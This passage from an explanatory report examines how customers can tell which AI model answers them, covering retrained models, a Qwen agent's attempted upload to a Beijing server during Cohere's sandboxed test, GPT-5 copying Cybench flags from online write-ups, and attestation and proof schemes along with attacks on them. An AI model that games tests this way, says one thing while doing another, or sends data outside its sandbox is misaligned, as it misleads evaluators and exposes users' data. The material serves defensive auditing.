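Both studies mainly changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. Reviewers who repeat a review after switching models might therefore see no difference if they use a neutral system prompt, even if the new model writes worse code for their organisation. CrowdStrike recommends testing an agent in the environment where the company will use it.

### Retrained and renamed models

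Some of this behaviour may survive when a company trains a model further and sells it under another name. In a November 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on China warn that a model can pass into other products under new names, and that each product carries the original's training and behaviour.

CrowdStrike found some support for this when it tested DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. The political phrases affected it much as they affected R1, and often more strongly. An auditor who correctly identified its base as Llama, an American model family, would have misjudged its behaviour.

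Further training can also remove unwanted behaviour. Hirundo, an Israeli security startup, says that Alibaba's Qwen gave censored or politically biased answers to 89.8% of sensitive political prompts, and that Hirundo's edited version did so for 2.8%. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Hirundo used 500 prompts on 15 topics. Hirundo sells this kind of editing, and it tested political answers rather than security. Still, an edit that changed answers this much could also change the results of a security test, for better or worse.

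### Tools and network connections

Models given the same tools may use them differently. CAISI examined transcripts of agents attempting 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges where the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution online, and one in which o3, another OpenAI model, did so. In one case, GPT-5 used a command-line program to download a published write-up and copy the flag from it. CAISI found no such cases for the DeepSeek, Qwen or Claude models it tested.

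Four cases are too few to rank the models, and CAISI didn't run every model the same number of times. But reviewers who had watched only Claude on these tasks might have concluded that the agent wouldn't use its internet access, and left that access on.

A dispute in October 2026 was about where a model might send data. On 23 October, the Canadian AI company Cohere was security-testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, it then gathered details about the computer it was on and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing.

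The attempt failed because Cohere had run the model in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with no internet connection. The file contained short placeholder text, and Cohere doesn't claim that any data got out. But it says the request could have reached the server from a developer's laptop with ordinary network access. That worried people because companies often choose open-weight models to keep their data on their own machines.

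Outside researchers mostly favoured an innocent explanation. As The Indian Express describes it, Alibaba probably used thousands of practice environments to train the model to work as an agent. If those environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default.

Critics also objected to how Cohere had investigated the cause. Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it complete the rest, and some of the addresses it produced belonged to Alibaba. This shows that the model has learned those addresses, but it is only weak evidence of how often the model would contact them unprompted. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without being given part of a command, and it published the raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour.

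According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, an initially sceptical researcher reviewed the records and found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions.

Cohere doesn't claim to know the cause. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere's blog post considers both a harmless remnant of training and a deliberate mechanism for calling home, and says that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which is right. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang acknowledged that Cohere's own models also behave strangely when they try to escape their sandboxes. Alibaba had not commented when these reports appeared. Cohere sells models to governments and competes with Qwen,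 so it stands to gain if customers become wary of free Chinese models.

Training seems the more likely explanation, since a mechanism designed to steal data would probably send something more useful than placeholder text. But behavior learned by accident could still send a real file to the wrong place. Cohere put the frequency of these attempts at fewer than one in 100,000 actions, which could still mean up to 100 attempts a week in a service that handles 10 million actions a week. A review of 1,000 actions would have at most about a 1% chance of catching one.

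### Risks from the model and risks from the host

A customer who hears that a product uses DeepSeek may worry about how the model behaves and who can read the prompts. Who can read them depends on which company hosts the model. Nathan Lambert, cited in Willison (2025), points out that model weights alone can't reveal anything to their creators. A file of parameters can't open a network connection. DeepSeek receives a company's prompts if the company calls DeepSeek's own API, but not if it runs the weights on its own servers.

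The Cohere case complicates Lambert's point but doesn't contradict it. In an agent, the software around the model runs the commands the model writes, so the model can cause data to leave the organization, but only if that software and the network allow it.

For a product that has passed a review, the possible changes look like this:

| Change | Effect on behaviour | Who can read the prompts |
|---|---|---|
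| New model, same host | Resistance to injections, refusals, code and tool use may all change | The same host as before |
| Same model, new host | Usually similar, apart from the host's settings and filters | The new host |
| New model and new host | May change in all these ways | The new host |
| New model on the customer's own servers | May change in all these ways | No outside host, unless an agent sends data out |

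A host that serves exactly the named model can still record everything its customers send. A relay between the application and the host can do the same, and can also alter the answer on its way back. A perfect fingerprint match does not show whether the host or relay is doing any of this. A customer who discovers that a trusted host has substituted another model has good reason to repeat the behavioural tests, but the substitution alone does not mean that anyone new has seen their data.

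Some risks depend on both the model and its host. A host may put a filter that blocks most jailbreaks in front of a weak model, so a customer who moves the model to their own servers could lose that protection without realising that it came from the filter.

### When the substitute is safer

A substitution can also make a product more secure. A supplier that secretly replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 would probably make the product harder to hijack. New releases often resist attacks better than the ones they replace, so a customer who insists on the reviewed version may be keeping its known weaknesses. But the customer can't tell whether a substitution has improved or weakened security without testing the new model.

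A stronger reason not to worry too much about the model's identity is that controls around it may matter more. Suppose that limits on what an agent can do stop 95% of successful hijackings from causing any harm, whichever model it runs. With the invented rates used above, the results would be:

| Model | Harmful outcomes without limits | Harmful outcomes with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed model only | 1.0% | 0.05% |
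| 20% of requests to the substitute | 3.2% | 0.16% |
| Substitute only | 12.0% | 0.60% |

In this example, the substitute with limits is safer than the reviewed model without them. Cohere's sandbox, a real case of such a limit, blocked the upload without anyone having to know which model was running or why it had tried to reach Beijing. Allowing the agent to contact only approved addresses, or requiring a person to approve each upload, would also have stopped it.

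The example assumes that the limits work equally well for both models. That assumption is reasonable for a firewall, but less so for a system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in documents, since the new model may not obey it as reliably. Checks on generated code fall somewhere in between. Booz Allen says the flaws in its test often got past standard code review and security scanners, and showed up only when its researchers tested the programs' security.

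A firewall also does not prevent mistakes in work that the agent is allowed to do. An assistant with permission to send email can send a confidential file to the wrong customer. For such tasks a company has to rely on the model's behaviour, so it needs to test every model that might answer, including the fallback used when the usual one is busy or refuses.

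## Can records, hardware or cryptography establish which model answered?

A company that wants to test every model its assistant might use first needs a list of them. A supplier can provide one, but the company then depends on the supplier's honesty and record-keeping. The server that generated the answer could provide better evidence, either a signed statement from its processor or a mathematical proof of its calculation. Both methods exist, but they still require trust in someone.

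### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists the models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, and SPDX has had profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0.

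Suppose Harbour, an invented company, sells an email assistant. It trained Birch 3.1, an open-weight model, on its own data and renamed the result. When its servers are busy, it sends requests to Cedar 1, a proprietary model. The relevant part of a CycloneDX record might look like this:

| Item | Main model | Fallback model | CycloneDX field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Harbour | Cedar's developer | `supplier` |
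| Name and version | Harbour Mail 2.4 | Cedar 1 | `name`, `version` |
| Base model | Birch 3.1 | Unknown | `pedigree` |
| File hash | SHA-256 hash of the weights | None, because Harbour never receives the file | `hashes` |
| Later training | One round on support emails | Unknown | `pedigree`, `modelCard` |
| Host | A rented server | The developer's API | `services` |

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Harbour can therefore compare hashes to check that the copy of Birch it downloaded is the one Birch's developer published. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the food delivery company DoorDash checks its model files this way and accepts only secure file formats. Some older formats can run hidden code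 when a program opens them.

A bill of materials is most useful when someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a flaw in Birch 3.1, a customer can search its records for every product built on that model. In June 2026 a member of Congress filed an amendment that would require this kind of record for AI used by the Defense Department (House Rules Committee, 2026). The record would need enough detail for the department to assess quickly how a newly found vulnerability affects a system.

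But a bill of materials records only what the supplier declared. If Harbour's host loads an older model one night to save memory, the record will still list Harbour Mail 2.4. A digital signature on the record would show who wrote it and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was true. Harbour can't fill in the whole column for Cedar 1, and if Cedar's developer gives that name to a new release, the entry will be out of date without any visible change.

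A log of responses gives more specific evidence because it records a model name for each answer, but a relay can rewrite that name. A developer could prevent this by signing each response together with the model name and a hash of the request, since a relay can't forge the signature. The customer would still have to trust what the developer says about its own servers. The check would also fail when a relay legitimately reformats a request.

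### Who has to tell whom in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, but most of that information goes to regulators and business customers. The main duties are:

| Who discloses | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical details, including architecture, training and testing |
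| Model developer | Companies building AI systems on the model | The model's capabilities and limits, and how to integrate it |
| Model developer | The public | A summary of the training data |
| Company providing a chatbot | Its users | Notice that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |

Under the Act, the shopper from the start of this report would learn that a machine was answering, but the Act has no general rule that a chatbot must name its model. Harbour is in a better position because Cedar's developer must give it documentation. However, the documentation describes the model Harbour means to use, and a relay between Harbour and the developer could still send requests to a different one.

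Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the duties to regulators and to companies building on it, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company becomes a model developer itself if it retrains someone else's model using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2 would be well past that limit, because its training took roughly three times as much computing as its base. Such a company has to document only what it changed, but in the template for the public summary, the Commission also asks for the names of any models that the new one was built from. In principle, a customer could therefore find the base model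 there even if the company hasn't named it elsewhere.

FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a bipartisan US bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set transparency rules for large models. The rules would require developers to describe their training data, its governance, the computing they used and the model's possible unintended consequences. These descriptions would help a customer who already knows which model a product runs. The bill would also exempt "fully open-source" models, which are the easiest for another company to rename.

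### American lists of unwanted models

Some American lawmakers want to know which models companies use, mainly to keep Chinese ones out. On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

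Uren notes that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees think router spending data could greatly understate total use of these models because OpenRouter's billing doesn't record use of models that companies run on their own servers.

The investigators therefore requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and reviewed internal evaluation records. Airbnb said it used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash said it had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Asking companies directly required no fingerprinting, but it depends on them knowing what they run and answering truthfully, and three large companies can't represent the whole economy.

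The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American phone networks. The committees argue that a renamed model would be harder to trace than equipment. One of their five groups of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

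The committees also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak adds that organisations couldn't use federal cybersecurity grants to buy the models. The investigation may already have influenced Cursor, which told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

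Uren finds the committees' account of the specific security risks vague. They warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, but he points out that this is probably true of any AI system. He finds it reassuring that DoorDash treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. His argument is a fair criticism of a ban based on origin alone, although origin could still matter to a buyer worried about sanctions or future licence terms.

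In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek technology off their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants Congress to pass his No Adversarial AI Act, which would extend the ban to every model from a foreign adversary.

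According to The Indian Express, the order also covers third-party services "developed using DeepSeek". A chatbot that calls DeepSeek's API is clearly covered. A service running DeepSeek's downloaded weights on American servers presumably is too, but Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers.

Other products are harder to classify. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers is partly American and partly Chinese in origin. Another company could train a Llama model the same way and never mention R1. The phrase, if taken literally, might even cover an accounting program whose developers used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

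### Checking a renamed or retrained model

Suppose a federal agency is buying Harbour's assistant and wants to make sure it doesn't contain DeepSeek. If Harbour had only renamed a DeepSeek file, the agency could compare the file's hash with that of DeepSeek's published file, and a match would prove that the two files are identical. But further training, quantization or conversion to another file format changes the hash, so a different hash doesn't rule out that Harbour's file came from DeepSeek's.

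If Harbour gives the auditor its weights, the auditor can compare the numbers themselves. Further training usually moves each parameter only slightly, so a retrained model stays close to its base. Two models that companies trained separately have largely unrelated parameters, even if they have the same architecture. Write W for all the parameters of the suspected base model and W′ for Harbour's, arranged in the same order. The relative distance is

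|W′ − W| / |W|

A value near zero is strong evidence of copying. Someone hiding a copy could shuffle the model's internal units, which reorders the parameters without changing the answers, so a careful auditor would try to match up the two models' units before comparing their parameters.

Without a product's weights, the auditor has to study its behaviour. LLMPrint, the test of descent described earlier, suits this situation fairly well because DeepSeek's weights are public. In its developers' experiments, it recognised about nine in ten retrained models and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated ones. Suppose 1,000 products are up for approval and 50 of them contain a retrained DeepSeek model. At those rates, the test would flag about 45 of the 50 and up to 14 of the other 950, so up to about a quarter of the flagged products would be false positives. Testing all 1,000 would also take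 30 million requests if none of them returned token probabilities. The test makes more sense as a follow-up for a few suspicious products than for screening all of them.

Distillation is even harder to trace. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers contains no copied DeepSeek parameters, so comparing weights would point to Llama. CrowdStrike found that such a model can still behave like R1, but an auditor can't easily tell where a shared behaviour came from. The agency would need Harbour's training records and a contract that penalises false records.

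Proving which model a product descends from wouldn't show how the product behaves either. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that someone can strip the safeguards from one Chinese open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of computing. An agency needs to know where the model came from to obey the order, but it also has to test the assistant if it wants a secure one.

### How a server proves what it loaded

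Attestation uses special hardware to check the software on a server. Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read or change, even if the machine's owner controls the operating system. Cai and colleagues explain that Nvidia supports this on its Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors, so a whole language model can run inside one. Attestation could work like this:

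1. The model's developer publishes a hash of the weights, h = H(W), where H is the hash function.
2. The host puts h in the server software, which refuses to load a file with any other hash.
3. The processor measures the software as it starts, by calculating m = H(software, h). A different program or weight hash would give a different m.
4. The customer's software sends the server a fresh random number n. The processor signs a report containing m, n and the hash of an encryption key k that the protected environment has just created.
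5. The customer's software checks the signature against the processor maker's certificate, compares m with the published value, and confirms that n is the number it sent.
6. It encrypts the request with k and accepts only an answer that comes back over the same connection.

The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report. The key prevents the host from producing reports on a server running the promised model while answering the customer's requests on another server running a cheaper one. The second server can't read the requests, because the key never leaves the first server's protected environment.

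The customer can't calculate the correct m unless somebody publishes the server software. The measurement is also of little use to anyone who hasn't inspected that software, because a program that loads the right model but forwards half the requests elsewhere would still have a valid measurement. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source server software and a way to distribute and verify model hashes. Hosts update their software often, and each update changes m, so someone has to keep checking new versions.

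### The cost of attestation

Encrypting data as it enters and leaves the graphics processor slows it down a little. Cai and colleagues measured this with Llama-3-8B on a single Nvidia H100:

| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% slower |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% slower |
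| Total tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
| Total tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |

A commercial host normally handles many requests at once and charges by the token, so the last row matters most for its costs. If the card costs $3 an hour, protection raises the cost of a million tokens from about $0.86 to $0.88. For someone who rents the whole card for a single stream of requests, the cost rises from about $7.12 to $8.42. An extra 11 milliseconds before the first word is too short for a person to notice.

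These figures come from one small model on one card. A model with a trillion parameters needs many cards, and protecting the traffic between them could add overhead that this experiment didn't measure. The host also has to buy suitable hardware, publish its software and maintain the checking tools. Slow adoption seems more likely to result from these expenses, and perhaps from customers not caring enough to pay for them, than from a 3% loss of throughput.

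Some services already offer attestation. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, an iPhone sends data to a server only if the server's attested software appears in a public log. Apple designed this mainly for privacy. By 2025, two smaller companies, Tinfoil and Phala, were selling access to open-weight models in attested environments. In practice, a customer who wants such evidence has to choose an open-weight model and a specialist host, because users of the best-known proprietary APIs have generally had to trust the model name in the response.

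### What the customer still has to trust

Cai and colleagues say that attestation moves the customer's trust from the host to the hardware maker. The customer must trust the maker to protect its signing keys and to design processors that keep them secret. The host still owns the building and the machine, so the party with the opportunity to substitute a model also has physical access to the processor.

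*TEE.fail* (2025), from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes such an attack. They put a device between a server's processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic and recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000. A dishonest host could use these keys to sign a report for a protected environment that didn't exist. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. The attack takes skill and leaves equipment that an inspector could find, so cheating under attestation is still considerably harder than changing a model name.

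A router outside the protected environment can undo the guarantee without any attack. Suppose Harbour's customers connect to Harbour's own server, which decrypts each email and passes it to an attested host. The host can prove to Harbour, but not to Harbour's customers, that it runs Birch 3.1, and Harbour could send their emails to any other model. To prevent this, each customer's software would have to check the attestation report and encrypt directly to the protected environment, or Harbour's router would have to run inside an attested environment too.

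Because Cedar 1's weights are closed, outsiders can't download the file to check any hash its developer publishes. They have to trust the developer, or an auditor the developer has allowed to examine the file. The hash is still useful for comparison over time. If it stays the same from March to May, the weights haven't changed, and a customer who tested the model in March knows that at least this part of the product is the same. If it changes, the customer knows to repeat the tests, even if the developer gave no notice.

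An answer depends on more than the weights. A hash of the weights would be the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards, and it would not reveal steering vectors, which leave the weight file unchanged. A report that includes measurements of the software, its settings and the system prompt could detect these differences, as long as the server loads nothing else afterwards.

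A valid attestation report also doesn't show that a model is safe. If a developer trained a model to write insecure code for certain customers, attestation would still confirm that those customers were getting that model. Attestation is most useful to a customer after a security review, because it can link later answers to the weights and software that the reviewers tested.

### Proving the calculation instead

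A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the host first publishes a commitment to its weights, C = Commit(W, r), where r is a secret random number. The commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. For each prompt x and answer y, the host then proves this statement:

"I know W and r such that C = Commit(W, r), and running the model with weights W on x gives y."

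If the host samples tokens at random, both sides also have to fix the random seed in advance. Otherwise, the host could try many seeds and choose the answer it prefers. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. A relay can't swap in another model's answer, because the proof wouldn't match it. The proof relies on mathematics, so the customer doesn't have to trust a processor maker, but somebody still has to vouch that C is a commitment to the named model.

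The obstacle is that generating a proof takes far longer than running the model. The host has to convert billions of multiplications into a form it can prove, usually with whole numbers in place of decimals. *zkLLM* (2024) reports proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reports about 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. At that speed, proving a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. Cai and colleagues also consider the overhead substantial for large models. A customer might accept that delay for one disputed answer in a lawsuit, but hardly for a chatbot.

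A less demanding check is to rerun some of the prompts on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. Requiring an exact match doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with the models set to always pick the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different hardware and software round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token alters the text that follows.

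*TOPLOC* (2025), from the AI company Prime Intellect, gets around this by comparing the model's internal numbers while allowing small differences. As the model generates an answer, the host records the largest values in its last internal layer and compresses them into a 258-byte code for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights later runs the prompt and finished answer through the model and recomputes those values. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. In its developers' tests, the method detected every changed model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.

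The checker doesn't have to examine every answer. Suppose a host uses a substitute for 1% of 10,000 answers, and the checker picks 5% of all answers at random after the host has committed to its codes. The chance of missing every substituted answer is

(1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^10,000 ≈ 0.7%

The statistical tests described earlier need many answers because each answer provides only a little evidence. This method should expose the host from a single substituted answer, if it is as accurate in use as it was when evaluated.

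But a dishonest host could have a cheaper model write the answer and then have the named model read it to produce the code. The code would be genuine because the named model did process those words. The host would save less because it would have to run both models, but reading an answer takes less compute than writing one. A checker could add a test like API-TAIL, which measures whether the named model was likely to choose those words.

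*SVIP* (2024) checks the model without rerunning it. The host returns the answer with a processed version of the model's internal numbers, and a small network checks whether they fit the prompt. A trusted party trains this network and gives the customer a secret that the host doesn't know, which makes the numbers hard to fake. In its developers' tests, the check took less than a hundredth of a second, with false negative rates below 5% and false positive rates below 3%.

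These savings require trusting more people. TOPLOC needs a checker who has the model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models unless the developer lets someone check a closed one. SVIP needs the host to reveal the model's internal numbers and a third party to keep the secret. Neither method is much help to a customer of a shadow API that sells a proprietary model, because the reseller doesn't have the internal numbers and the developer has no reason to provide them.

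### Telling an auditor without telling an attacker

An operator may be willing to name its model to an auditor but not to the public. The simplest arrangement is a confidentiality agreement. The AI Act already requires European regulators to keep the technical documentation they receive confidential. Such arrangements depend on the recipient keeping the secret, and the American committees published some of what Airbnb and DoorDash had told them.

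The auditor also needs to know that the operator didn't change its story later. A hash commitment can provide this. Harbour publishes

c = H(model name, version, weight hash, r)

where r is a long random number, and gives the auditor everything inside the brackets. The auditor recalculates the hash and sees that it matches. If a security incident happens in June, Harbour can't claim that it had declared a different model in March, because no other details would produce the same c.

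The random number r is essential because without it, an attacker could list every well-known model and version in a few minutes, then hash each entry and see which one matched c. If r is 256 bits long, there are far too many possibilities to try.

The commitment keeps the model's name out of public documents, but an attacker who can send prompts to the assistant may still be able to fingerprint the model. The commitment also proves only what Harbour declared, not which model ran. Harbour could connect the two by adding attestation. Software in the protected environment would compare the hash of the loaded weights with the hash inside the commitment and report only whether they matched. The public would then know that the model was the one the auditor had examined, without learning its name.

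A government buyer could use a similar check for banned models. The protected software could compare the loaded file's hash with a list of published DeepSeek hashes and report whether it matches. This would detect a renamed file but not a retrained model, so the auditor would still have to examine the weights or training records in confidence.
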